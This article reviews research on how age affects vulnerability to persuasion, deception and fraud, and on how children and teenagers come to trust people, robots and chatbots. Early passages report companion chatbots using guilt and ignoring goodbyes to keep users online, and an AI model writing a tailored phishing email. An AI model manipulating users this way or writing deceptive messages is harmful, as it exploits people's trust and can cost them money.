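# How vulnerability to AI persuasion and deception differs with age

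## What it means for one age group to be more vulnerable

Vulnerability to persuasion and deception is the extent to which others can lead a person into beliefs or actions that harm that person. Developmental psychologists study it in children, who have to decide whom to believe before they know much about the world. Researchers on ageing study it mostly through fraud. Computer scientists have recently begun to measure how far a chatbot can shift a person's opinion. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained to produce text. They can talk with people of any age at very little cost.

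*Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024), an editorial that introduces a set of studies, reports no clear consensus on whether older people fall victim to fraud more readily, although the very young and the very old are commonly assumed to be the easiest to mislead. The disagreement is partly because "more vulnerable" can mean several things. A group may face more attempts to deceive it, fall for a larger share of them, or lose more each time. It may also believe more of everything it hears, true or false. Two researchers who measure different things can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either having made a mistake.

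### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, whether by fair or unfair means. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a fair example. A person tells the model GPT-4 that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel in the World Trade Center towers. The model replies that steel can fail without melting, since it loses about half its strength at 650 °C, and jet fuel burns hotter than that. In the experiment, which had 2,190 participants, three rounds of such conversation gave people reasons they could check and lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. The effect persisted two months later.

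Manipulation is persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Companion apps, chatbots that play a friend or partner, sometimes do this when a user says goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had an LLM play the user, chat for a few turns and then say goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies tempted the user with a reward for staying, and some ignored the goodbye. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, which is a poor reason to stay online but may keep a person there.

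Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Bengio and colleagues include a phishing email (a message that poses as something legitimate to get a click or a password) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-written profile of its target. The email compliments the recipient on a recent paper, proposes a joint research project and asks them to click for details. The sender intends to deceive, so this is deception whether or not a model can intend anything. Deception also doesn't require lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that lying has no universally accepted definition, but the dictionary definition requires a false statement, and a cloned voice on the telephone can deceive someone before it has stated anything.

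Manipulation is hard to define precisely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) explains. If it means "getting around reasoning" in the sense of escaping it altogether, then nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure don't count, because the target usually notices them and thinks about them. If it means any influence other than rational argument, then graphic warnings about smoking count, and so does dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery, with deception as a special case, and others as pressure that stops short of coercion. The definition most relevant to age is Joel Rudinow's from 1978, that to manipulate someone is to use deception or play on their supposed weakness. By this definition, a sentence that is innocent when said to one person can be manipulative when said to another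 whose weakness the speaker has in mind.

The working definition leaves some cases unclear. Deception is still worth distinguishing from other persuasion because the defences differ. Checking the facts can expose a fake research project, but it does little against an appeal to guilt.

### Exposure, susceptibility and the size of the loss

Exposure is how many attempts a person meets, and of what kind. Susceptibility is the chance that a given attempt works on a given person. Vulnerability, in the sense of expected harm, combines both with the size of the loss:

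H = E × p × L

E is the number of attempts in a year, p is the probability that each one succeeds, and L is the average loss from a successful attempt. The figures in the following table are invented.

| | Attempts a year (E) | Chance of success (p) | Loss per success (L) | Expected harm a year (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adult | 40 | 2% | $300 | $240 |
| Older adult | 20 | 1.5% | $1,600 | $480 |

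The older adult is harder to fool and faces half as many attempts, but their expected harm is twice as high. The younger adult would appear more susceptible in a laboratory test, while the older one would appear more vulnerable in a bank's loss records. A remedy can also target a single term of the formula. If the bank limited the older adult's average loss to $800, for example, their expected harm would fall to $240 even if their judgement did not change.

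Real attempts differ in kind, so a fuller calculation works out E × p × L for each kind and adds the results. The *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026), from the BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust, the educational arm of a North American network of consumer bureaus, uses a similar calculation. Its risk index multiplies a scam type's share of all reports by the proportion of that type's reports that include a loss, and then by the type's median loss relative to the overall median. Investment scams rank first on the index although they made up only 1.4% of reports in 2025. The index is an imperfect measure of expected harm because people choose whether to report, and because a median is little affected by the rare ruinous losses that raise an average.

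The invented pair roughly matches real data from 2024, when people aged 65 and over had the lowest share of reports with a loss but, according to BBB, the highest median loss. A year later, their share of reports with a loss was the highest of any age group.

The number of victims in an age group depends on both how many people encounter scams and how susceptible they are, so researchers have to separate people who resisted an attempt from people who never encountered one. The FINRA Foundation's *Exposed to Scams* drew on interviews with 18 people and a survey of 1,408 more, all of whom had reported a fraud to the same tracker. It compared those who had lost money with those who had encountered a scam but lost none.

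Age groups can differ in their exposure to deception even if their judgement is equally good, because companies build different products for different customers. In *Identifying Deceptive Patterns Across Three Age Groups*, Hassan and Assal (2026) studied deceptive patterns, which are interface designs that trick or push users into things they did not mean to do. One researcher spent half an hour in each of 30 apps: 8 for teenagers, 17 for adults under 50 and 5 for people of 50 and over. Nagging appeared in 28 of the 30 apps and in all three age groups, but other tactics differed. DramaBox, which the study discusses among the teenagers' apps, had users watch adverts or invite friends to unlock the next episode. Shopping apps for adults ran countdown timers and notices such as "Only 1 left". In the older group, the television app CTV showed a bright button for the latest episode that led to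 a demand for a subscription.

The apps for older adults had fewer of these patterns overall, but there were only five such apps, and Hassan and Assal did not adjust the counts for that. Older people probably also use the mainstream apps that the study categorized as "adults". The walkthrough supports only the modest conclusion that the kind of pressure a person faces depends partly on whom the app is for. Hassan and Assal also write that apps strategically exploit teenagers' developing impulse control, but the walkthrough can't establish that because it included no teenagers or designers.

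### Discernment and response bias

Susceptibility also depends on both how well people tell fake messages from real ones and how readily they believe messages in general. If a test shows people only fake messages and counts how many they believe, someone who believes nothing gets a perfect score, but would also ignore a real warning from the bank.

Signal detection theory deals with this problem. Psychologists first used it in studies of perception, to find out how well listeners could tell a faint tone from silence. Applied to messages, it assumes that each one gives a person some impression of truth, strong or weak. True messages make a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap, and the person answers "true" whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Discernment is how far apart the two sets lie. Response bias is where the person puts the threshold. Stanislaw and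 Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

In these formulas, H is the hit rate, the share of true messages that a person believes, rather than harm as before. F is the share of false messages that the person believes. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A d' of zero means that the person cannot tell true messages from false ones. A negative c means that the person is inclined to believe messages, and a positive c means that they are inclined to disbelieve them.

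In an invented example, Anna believes 90% of true messages and 50% of false ones, so her d' is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 and her c is −0.64. Ben believes 69% of true messages and 22% of false ones, which gives z values of 0.50 and −0.77, a d' of 1.27 and a c of +0.14. They are about equally good at telling true from false but have opposite biases. On a test made up only of false messages, Anna would look more than twice as gullible as Ben.

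Whether Ben's caution serves him better depends on the messages he receives. If 5 messages in every 100 are false, Anna believes two or three of them and wrongly dismisses nine or ten true ones, while Ben believes about one false message and dismisses 29 true ones. His caution may serve him better when believing one false message could empty his bank account, but may serve him worse when the true messages come from a doctor.

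The measures assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect, and researchers cannot test it with true-or-false answers alone. If the widths differ, d' changes with a person's bias even when their discernment stays the same.

An age difference means something different once discernment, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, is separated from a general tendency to answer "false". In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people aged 18 to 88 judged news headlines. Older participants had better discernment, but they were also more inclined to call headlines false. Both tendencies reduce the number of fake headlines a person believes, so that number alone would overstate older people's advantage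 in discernment. Analytical thinking was more strongly associated with discernment than age was (a coefficient of 0.66 against 0.38 in the same model). Sultan and colleagues also point to an earlier study of an intervention that seemed to make people better at spotting misinformation but had instead made them more inclined to answer "false".

### Age, generation and the individual

Most research on age compares people of different ages at one moment. A 75-year-old and a 25-year-old who take the same test in 2026 differ in age, but they also belong to different generations. The older person was already in middle age when the web reached ordinary homes. If that person does worse at recognising a fake login page, the cause may be ageing itself or having learned about such pages late. If ageing is the cause, today's 25-year-olds will have the same difficulty in 2076, but if the cause is late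 learning, they won't, though they may struggle with newer kinds of deception.

Following the same people for decades helps separate the effects of age from those of birth year, but the scams change in the meantime. Age is the year of the test minus the year of birth, so no study can vary one of the three while keeping the other two fixed. Researchers need outside knowledge to decide which of them explains a difference in vulnerability.

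Sultan and colleagues caution that older people who take part in online experiments probably have better digital skills than others their age, so the results could overstate how well older people do.

Even an accurate group average is weak evidence about any one person. If older adults scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than younger adults on a test of discernment, and both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a large study would easily detect the difference. But in random pairs of one older and one younger adult, the older one would score higher only about 58% of the time. Someone who used age alone to pick the more discerning person would therefore be wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

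### Lasting traits and passing states

Some of the things that make a person easy to mislead are fairly stable, such as weak self-control or a habit of going with the first answer that comes to mind, while others, such as grief, illness or a bad night's sleep, are temporary. Loneliness can be either, lasting a few months after a move or persisting for years. Yang and colleagues list both kinds of risk factor for older adults, including cognitive decline, low conscientiousness and social isolation. They also list protective factors, among them a better understanding of emotions, which may help older people notice when an offer is suspicious.

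Several of these risks also apply to people of thirty. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes a national survey in which fraud victims had more stressful life events, less support from family and friends, and stronger emotional responses. The survey doesn't establish whether these conditions came before the fraud, and losing one's savings is itself stressful. But if they do make people more susceptible, then p in the harm formula changes with a person's circumstances. Bereavement and serious illness are more common late in life, so an average difference between age groups could come partly from how many people in each group are going through such events.

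Experiments can establish the direction of cause and effect for at least one temporary state, being in a hurry. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, participants became worse at telling true from false when they had to answer quickly, but they did not become more trusting or more suspicious overall. People who did well on a test of analytical thinking were better at this than others with or without the time limit, and the researchers found no credible evidence that the limit reduced their advantage.

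## How young children decide whom to believe, from people to robots

Adults can check a headline against what they already know, but a three-year-old knows far less and learns the names of most things from other people. Experiments since 2004 have found that by the age of three or four, children show selective trust, meaning they prefer some informants (people who tell them things) to others on grounds such as past accuracy. Psychologists had long assumed that children this young believe whatever they hear, a view that Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn From Others*, trace to Jean Piaget. Many three-year-olds will follow the same deceptive adult to the wrong cup eight times in a row, and much of the research on ages 3 to 6 tries to reconcile this with selective trust.

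### The selective trust experiment

The developmental psychologists Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris published the basic experiment in 2004, and Koenig and Harris extended it a year later. In the first of its two stages, a child watches two unfamiliar people name objects the child already knows, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. In the version that Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) describe in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, for instance, the unreliable woman called a ball a dog and a bicycle a shoe.

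In the second stage, the experimenter brings out an object that the child has never seen and asks which of the two people the child would like to ask for its name (the "ask" question). The two people then give the object different names, such as "dax" and "wug", and the experimenter asks what the child thinks it is called (the "endorse" question). Many researchers add an "explicit judgement" question, such as which of the two people was better at naming things.

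The child can't know whether the object is a dax or a wug, because the experimenters made up both words. The only useful clue is which speaker was right about the ball and the apple. A child who ignores that clue will choose the accurate speaker about half the time, so researchers look for a rate above 50%.

Having children choose between two speakers' names for an object measures discernment, but it reveals almost nothing about response bias, meaning how ready they are to believe what they are told. A child who believes everybody and a child who doubts everybody both have to pick a name, and both will score around 50%. To measure response bias, a researcher has to present a single informant and see whether the child accepts what that person says. Sobel and Finiasz point out that this is also closer to ordinary life, because two adults seldom give different names to the same object in quick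 succession.

A child may prefer the accurate speaker without reasoning about her. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that children pay more attention to a speaker whose words match what they see, and so learn her new word more easily. Schütte and colleagues tested this by reversing the stages. First, 42 five-year-olds watched two women on video each call a different object the "Mido". The children found out only afterwards which woman could name ordinary things. When the experimenter then asked which object was the Mido, 37 children chose one of the two, and 29 of them chose the one the reliable woman had pointed to.

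Greater attention to her can't explain this, because neither woman had yet made a mistake when the children heard the claims. Sixteen of the 29 also gave the speakers' reliability as their reason. So at least some five-year-olds reason about who is competent, but the experiment doesn't show whether three-year-olds do.

### What changes between three and six

Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, used three meta-analyses to combine the results of 51 studies (88 experiments) of children aged 3 to 6. In the first, children favoured the more knowledgeable informant, and four-year-olds endorsed that person more often than three-year-olds did. In the second, children favoured informants with positive social characteristics, such as an attractive face or membership of the child's own group. Both effects were medium to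 large by conventional standards.

The third meta-analysis is the most relevant to deception, because a person who wants to mislead a child can easily be charming. It covered experiments in which the better-informed person was also the less appealing one. Three-year-olds showed no preference for the better-informed person, while children aged four to six did. Similarly, children generally prefer familiar people, but Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Development of Selective Trust*, cite experiments in which children aged four to six came to prefer an accurate stranger to a familiar person who had made mistakes.

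The change at age four is less sharp than this suggests. Sobel and Finiasz, summarising the same meta-analysis, report that children gave knowledge more weight than social appeal when deciding which name to accept, but not when choosing whom to ask. They also report that the effect of age was weak.

Their own analysis covered 63 papers on word learning, with 6,525 children, most aged between two and five. They compared 666 results, each from one group of children answering one type of question. Age accounted for about 8% of the variation in answers to the ask question, 3% for explicit judgements and less than 1% for the endorse question. These figures probably understate the effect of age within a single experiment, since the groups also faced different tasks. Even so, a child's age predicts little about the result unless one also knows how the experiment was set up.

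The set-up may also explain why the two reviews disagree about the endorse question. Tong and colleagues included only experiments with two informants, while Sobel and Finiasz also included experiments with one. When two informants gave different names for the new object, children under four were close to chance and older children were clearly above it. When only one informant named it, every age group did better than chance.

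That is weak evidence of good judgement in three-year-olds, because the average includes accurate informants, and a child who trusts everyone will always be right when the informant is accurate. Sobel and Finiasz also discuss experiments by Vanderbilt and colleagues in which preschoolers who met only one informant relied on her even when she had been inaccurate.

### Why a lie is harder to notice than a mistake

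When someone calls a ball a dog, a child only has to compare the word with the ball to notice the error. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) reviews evidence that infants as young as nine months are sensitive to such mismatches. A lie is harder to detect because a competent liar picks something the listener can't check. Cues such as a blush or a shifty glance don't reliably reveal a lie, and adults do badly when they have only such cues, even with people they know well. Children also get little practice at detecting lies because most communication is honest, with American adults reporting that they tell fewer than two lies a day.

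To see through a lie, a child has to suppose that the speaker knows the truth and wants the child to believe something else, then reject the statement and work out what is true. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, tested parts of this separately with children aged 3 to 5. Three-year-olds already preferred the word of a kind speaker to that of a mean one. Children had to be four before they understood that a statement was false when they heard that the speaker was a liar. They also began to recognise lies from the speaker's intention to deceive at around four, and kept improving at this until about six.

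A three-year-old may therefore avoid an unpleasant person but still have no defence against a pleasant one who has a reason to lie. Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that other people's interests and honesty are a bigger problem for a listener than their competence. If they are right, the naming experiment tests the smaller problem, because it measures only how children respond to competence.

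Vikram Jaswal and his students at the University of Virginia tested how three-year-olds respond when one person repeatedly misleads them, in an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told*. An adult hid a sticker under one of two coloured cups. She told some children that it was under the empty cup, and for the rest she silently placed an arrow on the empty cup. Each child could look under one cup and keep the sticker if it was there. Over eight rounds, the children who saw the arrow soon learned to look under the other cup. Nine of the 16 children who heard the adult speak never found the sticker.

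An earlier game by Couillard and Woodward, which Mascaro and Morin describe, made the deception even plainer. The children heard beforehand that the adult was "tricky", and she would keep the sticker if the child lost. She always pointed to the empty bowl. After ten rounds, the youngest children still hadn't learned to choose the other bowl.

Jaswal concludes that young children have a specific bias to believe what people tell them, which saves effort and usually works because parents mostly say what they believe. The persistence of the children who heard the adult speak is good evidence of trust, but the comparison with the arrow is harder to interpret. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* suggests that a child misled by an arrow may stop trusting the adult, or may keep trusting her and decide that the arrow meant something else, since an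 arrow is much more open to interpretation than spoken words.

Researchers also disagree about why three-year-olds keep believing unreliable informants. One possible explanation is executive function, the set of abilities that lets a person hold back a first response. Hermes and colleagues cite studies in which the children who stopped believing an unreliable informant were older or had better executive function. Mascaro and Morin doubt that this is the main cause. They point to five studies by Heyman and colleagues that found no robust correlation, and to three-year-olds' ability to reject a confident adult's claim when it contradicts what they have seen.

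Mascaro and Morin think that three-year-olds have most of the abilities they need to deal with deception but don't expect it. Three-year-olds playing hide-and-seek will announce where they are going to hide, or hide in full view. Carroll and colleagues trained three-year-olds to mislead an opponent by turning an arrow towards an empty box, and the children then also got better at misleading by pointing with a finger. They seem to have lacked the idea of deceiving someone more than the self-control to do it. Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties*, also attribute young children's trouble with hiding, lying and mistrusting liars to a trusting stance that supports verbal communication. But expectations are probably not the whole explanation. If they were, a warning should help, and the word "tricky" did little to help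 the youngest children in Couillard and Woodward's game.

Hermes and colleagues suggest that children begin with two quick rules, which could explain why three-year-olds are sometimes trusting and sometimes selective. When there is one informant, children believe that person, and when there are two, they believe whichever seems better overall. They use slower reasoning about particular abilities only when the quick rules give no clear answer. In one experiment, children preferred a strong person to a weak one even for learning the names of objects. When one person was strong and the other was knowledgeable, the same children chose the one whose ability suited the task.

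In signal detection terms, a three-year-old can have some discernment between two speakers but also a strong bias towards believing either one when that speaker is alone.

### A stranger at the school

*Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger* tested selective trust where the stakes appeared to be higher than in learning a wrong word for a toy. An unfamiliar adult approached 240 children aged 3 to 6 at their schools and told each child something the child knew to be true or false. The adult then tried to lead the child to another place on the school grounds.

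When the stranger was a woman, children were less willing to leave with her if she had been wrong, and this difference grew with age. Selective trust therefore affects what children do as well as which word they choose. But while children in the naming experiment should believe the accurate speaker, a cautious child would refuse to go with either stranger. Someone who knows a few true things about a child may have learned them to gain the child's trust. Treating accuracy as a sign of trustworthiness therefore gives a child some protection against an ill-informed stranger, but much less against one who has prepared.

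The difference could grow with age only because older children more often refuse the stranger who gets things wrong, so it doesn't show that older children are at greater risk from the prepared stranger.

When the stranger was a man, children were reluctant to leave whether or not he had been accurate. This may be because adults warn them about strange men in particular, but the man and the woman appeared in separate experiments and may have differed in other ways. Either way, a social characteristic seems to have mattered more than accuracy, at ages when children in the naming experiment usually rely on accuracy.

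### When the informant is a machine

If young children cared only about accuracy, they would trust a robot exactly as much as a person with the same record. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested this with 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5. Each child watched either a robot or a human adult name familiar objects, all correctly or all wrongly, and then heard the same informant name new ones. The robot was NAO, a humanoid model, as Li and Yow noted in an earlier conference abstract, *Do children really have a trust bias?*

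Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate human. Older children also treated the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate human alike, but younger children trusted the inaccurate human more. In Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, Li attributes children's selectivity to an emerging understanding of what makes a good source. That fits how they treated the robots, but it doesn't explain why younger children were more trusting of the inaccurate human.

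Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found a similar exception among 180 Chinese preschoolers, whose average age was just over four. Each child met an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children trusted the accurate machines and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they tended to trust humans even after mistakes.

Politeness could explain part of this. A child may agree with an adult without believing what they say, and may feel less need to be polite to a loudspeaker. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children had tested an adult's surprising claim for themselves and knew it was false. Of these, 43% still agreed with it in front of one kind of experimenter and 29% in front of another. Agreeing with a claim is therefore an imperfect measure of believing it, and the error could well be larger when the informant is human.

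*Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Stower, Kappas and Sommer. Parents guided 111 children aged 3 to 6 through online videos in which a robot and a human named the same things. If only one of the two had been accurate, children preferred that one. If both had been accurate, they preferred the robot. The younger children leaned more strongly towards the robot, and the preference for humans increased with age, especially when the human was reliable.

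*Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, which Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann presented at a conference in May 2026, describes two experiments with informants who didn't speak. Three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to follow a competent robot over an incompetent human. Five-year-olds followed the accurate robot, even though it showed few signs of acting on its own.

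| Study | Ages | Informants each child met | How the youngest children treated humans and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yow | 3 to 5 | One, robot or human | Trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot |
| Geng and colleagues | About 4 on average | One, voice assistant, robot or human | Trusted humans in general, but machines by their record (whole sample) |
| Stower and colleagues | 3 to 6 | A robot and a human, on video | Leaned towards the robot |
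| Goldman and colleagues | 3 and 5 | A robot and a human, without speech | Hesitated to follow an accurate robot over an inaccurate human |

The studies largely agree that accuracy matters to young children when a machine is the informant, but they disagree about whether the youngest children otherwise favor people or robots. The number of informants may explain some of this disagreement. A child who meets one inaccurate adult has to decide whether to reject what the adult says, and a general readiness to believe people will affect that decision. A child who meets an accurate robot and an accurate human has no mistakes to go on, so liking or novelty may determine which one the child believes. The children in Stower and colleagues' experiment also tended to choose the robot as a friend and as someone to tell a secret to.

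But Goldman and colleagues also set a robot against a human, and the three-year-olds in their study didn't readily side with the robot. The difference may be that a talking robot in a video seemed to have more of a mind than a silent one. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, quotes researchers on robot teachers who concluded that a robot's apparent psychological agency (whether it seems to think and act for itself) is critical to whether young children believe it. In Geng and colleagues' study, children's beliefs about agency also helped explain how much they trusted voice assistants and humans.

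Video itself is a less convincing explanation. In Sobel and Finiasz's analysis, children endorsed names about equally well whether the informants appeared live, on video, in photographs or as puppets. However, few of the experiments they reviewed combined live informants with the ask question, so they could have missed a difference on that question.

Chance is another possible explanation. If Li and Yow's four groups were equal in size, each had 30 children, with about 15 in the younger half and 15 in the older. An age difference found in such small groups needs to be replicated. The samples also came from different countries, and Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018, when fewer children had grown up with a voice assistant at home.

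In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) directly varied the kind of mind a robot seemed to have. Their 287 participants were aged 6 to 9, so mostly older than preschoolers. The children saw pictures of NAO robots that differed only in colour. An experimenter told them that one robot could think and remember, another could feel happy, sad or loving, a third could feel hunger and pain, and a fourth could do none of these things.

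In the first study, children rated how much they would like to learn from each robot on a scale from 0 to 3. The thinking robot averaged 2.25, the one with emotions 2.07, the one with bodily feelings such as hunger 1.86, and the one with no such abilities 1.27. The difference between the thinking robot and the emotional one was too small to be reliable, and children under eight didn't clearly prefer the thinking robot to the hungry one. In a later study, children trusted the thinking robot more than the emotional one on factual questions, but not on social ones. For the youngest children in this sample, a claim that a toy has feelings may increase their wish to learn from it almost as much as a claim that it can think.

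### A chatbot that is usually right

The unreliable informants in these experiments make mistakes that a child can recognize, such as calling a ball a dog. A modern chatbot hardly ever makes mistakes like that. It is more likely to be wrong about things a preschooler knows nothing about, where a false answer can sound exactly like a true one.

Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in 50 wrong, and a child can check four of its answers, the same number of objects each woman named before Schütte and colleagues' main test. The chance that the child sees no mistake is 0.98 to the fourth power, or about 92%. The true chance would probably be higher, because the answers a small child can check are the easy ones. To a child who sees no mistake, the chatbot has the same record as an informant who is never wrong. The standard experiment contrasts a speaker who is always right with one who is always wrong,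 so it can't show how children would respond to a source that is only occasionally wrong.

When children can't check whether speakers are accurate, they can judge them by how informative they are. In *The Quantity-Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026), 225 children aged 4 to 11 listened to two animal puppets explain made-up words. In the main condition, one puppet said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is true but useless. The other said things like "a dibleur is a bird", which could have been false for all the children knew. When the experimenter asked which puppet was best at explaining things, 98 of 114 children chose the informative one. Children also later preferred that puppet's names for unfamiliar objects. By the age of five, the preference appeared on every measure.

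In a second study, with 159 children, the researchers asked which of two speakers knew more. Children tended to choose the one who gave more information, for example that dibleurs are birds with a very long yellow beak. Bernard and colleagues suggest that the same inference can make LLMs seem competent before anyone has checked their answers, because they quickly produce detailed answers on almost any subject. However, the study didn't test a chatbot, and the children always had two speakers to compare. In one condition, the more informative puppet said obviously false things, such as that a bird is a shoe, and children turned away from it, but this safeguard again depends on their recognising the mistakes.

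Children may also trust a speaker who has been right about facts when that speaker makes other kinds of claims. Those who trust whoever seems better overall might believe a chatbot that is always right about dinosaurs when it says it will be lonely if they stop playing. The naming experiment can't show whether they would, because neither speaker was trying to get anything from the child.

The five-year-olds in Schütte and colleagues' study could reassess an earlier claim once they knew who was unreliable, but they found that out by hearing a woman call a baby a car. With a chatbot, someone else would often have to point out the mistake. A more relevant experiment would use a single informant whose few errors are all about things the child can't check, then measure whether a parent's correction changes what the child believes next time.

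## How older children and teenagers respond to robots and chatbots

A seven-year-old can easily see that a ball is not a dog, but may not want to say so when everyone else at the table says it is. In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied this kind of pressure in adults by asking them which of three lines matched a fourth, after several other people had all named the same wrong line. The right answer was obvious, so a person who gave the wrong one was probably going along with the group.

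### A group of robots that gets it wrong

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) first repeated Asch's line-judging experiment with 60 adults. Twenty judged the lines alone, 20 sat with three people who were secretly working with the experimenters, and 20 sat with three NAO robots, each 58 cm tall. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the whole group gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. In those rounds, adults sitting with people made more mistakes than adults who were alone, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the group's. Adults sitting with robots did about as well as those who were alone.

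The researchers then repeated the experiment with 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in Plymouth, testing 21 alone and 22 with the robots. The children tested alone scored 87% and those tested with the robots scored 75%, according to the University of Plymouth. When the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer. Each round offered only two wrong lines, so random mistakes would have matched it about half the time. The children did no worse in the six rounds where the robots were right, so it is unlikely that the robots just distracted them.

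The robots had a modest effect on the children's answers. If the university's scores refer to the 12 rounds in which the robots were wrong, children made about one and a half extra mistakes each, on average, and repeated the robots' answer in fewer than 20% of those rounds. Asch's students went along with a human group in 32% of such rounds.

The experiment didn't test children with a human group, because it is hard to find several children who can act convincingly as fellow participants. The results therefore can't show whether children yield more to robots than to other children. Vollmer and colleagues also accept that the children may have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who had brought the robots and treated them as participants. Adults may have found it easier to ignore robots that were much smaller than themselves.

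Later work has weakened the claim that adults resist. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, put a single robot into a group of people and found that adults did conform. A robot that disagreed with the group and gave the correct answer also helped adults answer correctly, though less than a human dissenter did. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) calls the findings on conformity to robots inconsistent, and cites only the Plymouth experiment for the idea that younger people conform more. Nobody appears to have replicated that experiment with children, so the idea still depends heavily on 43 pupils from one school.

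A larger comparison of children with adults suggests the opposite. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults play an online word game with either a robot or a woman on video. In each round, the partner suggested a name for a strange object, and the player chose one of three names before learning whether it was right. The partner's first four suggestions were correct and the next four were wrong. After each wrong suggestion, some partners admitted the mistake, some admitted it and apologised, and some said "haha I told you the wrong one".

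The older children trusted their partner less than either the younger children or the adults did, and became even more sceptical after errors. Unlike the adults, the children, especially the older ones, flatly rejected help from a partner who had misled them on purpose. However, the older children kept trusting for longer when a robot apologised, though not when a human did. That could matter for chatbots, which apologise readily when a user corrects them.

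These two experiments may be compatible, because a seven-year-old could be quick to give up on an unreliable source and still be reluctant to contradict three robots aloud. The Plymouth children already knew the answer and lost nothing by agreeing with the robots, whereas the players in the word game didn't know the answer and lost the round if they followed a bad partner.

### Chatbots that pupils built themselves

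Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, gave 115 American pupils aged roughly 8 to 18 a tool for building a chatbot, which required them to decide what would make it trustworthy. Pupils used three-level sliders to set traits such as how confident the chatbot sounded and how openly it explained its limits. When a pupil's instructions were vague, the tool secretly replaced the chatbot's replies with plausible but incorrect ones to give pupils errors to find.

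Pupils aged 10 to 13 set their chatbots' confidence at 2.62 on average, while those aged 14 to 18 set it at 2.29. The older group set transparency higher, at 2.59 compared with 2.28 for the younger group. In interviews, older pupils tended to say their trust depended on a chatbot admitting its limits, while younger pupils put more weight on its personality and whether it did its job.

Ten of the 34 chatbots that the younger pupils built for fun were designed to give incorrect or nonsensical answers. One pupil who had built a chatbot of this kind and a science chatbot called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. The pupil seems to have used "trustworthy" to mean predictable. A chatbot is predictable to the person who wrote its instructions, but other users would not know what those instructions were.

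Another pupil turned confidence and assertiveness "way up" on a chatbot that was supposed to be wrong, explaining that it had to seem sure of itself. The same pupil chose medium confidence for a school chatbot so that it would accept corrections. The pupil had a fairly sophisticated understanding of how a confident tone misleads people, so choosing a high confidence setting is poor evidence of gullibility.

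Ozturk and colleagues conclude that the younger group trusted its chatbots more than their "design fidelity" warranted, while the older group's trust was more conditional. Design fidelity is how closely a chatbot's replies followed its designer's instructions. An LLM rated it from 1 to 4, and the younger group's chatbots averaged 2.75 while the older group's averaged 3.10. Most of this gap came from the chatbots that younger pupils built for fun. On chatbots for schoolwork, the two groups scored 3.01 and 3.21, which was not a reliable difference. The researchers report no trust scores to compare with these ratings. Fidelity also differs from accuracy, since a chatbot that follows an instruction to be wrong can score well.

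The two age groups were also taught in different formats. The younger pupils attended a two-day summer camp in person, while the 15 older ones took weekly online classes over six weeks. Ozturk and colleagues say they cannot attribute the differences between the groups to age alone and treat them as hypotheses for later research.

### What changes in adolescence

Older children can test a source deliberately, whereas a preschooler mostly has to wait for it to make a mistake. In *Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025), 63 American pupils questioned a chatbot about dinosaurs, shoes or astronomy, and some began with questions they could already answer. A seventh-grade girl asked how big a T. rex was and which dinosaur could fly, and took the correct answers as a sign that the chatbot was reliable. This method is sensible, but it has the same limit as a preschooler's checks, because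 the answers a pupil can verify are mostly the easy ones.

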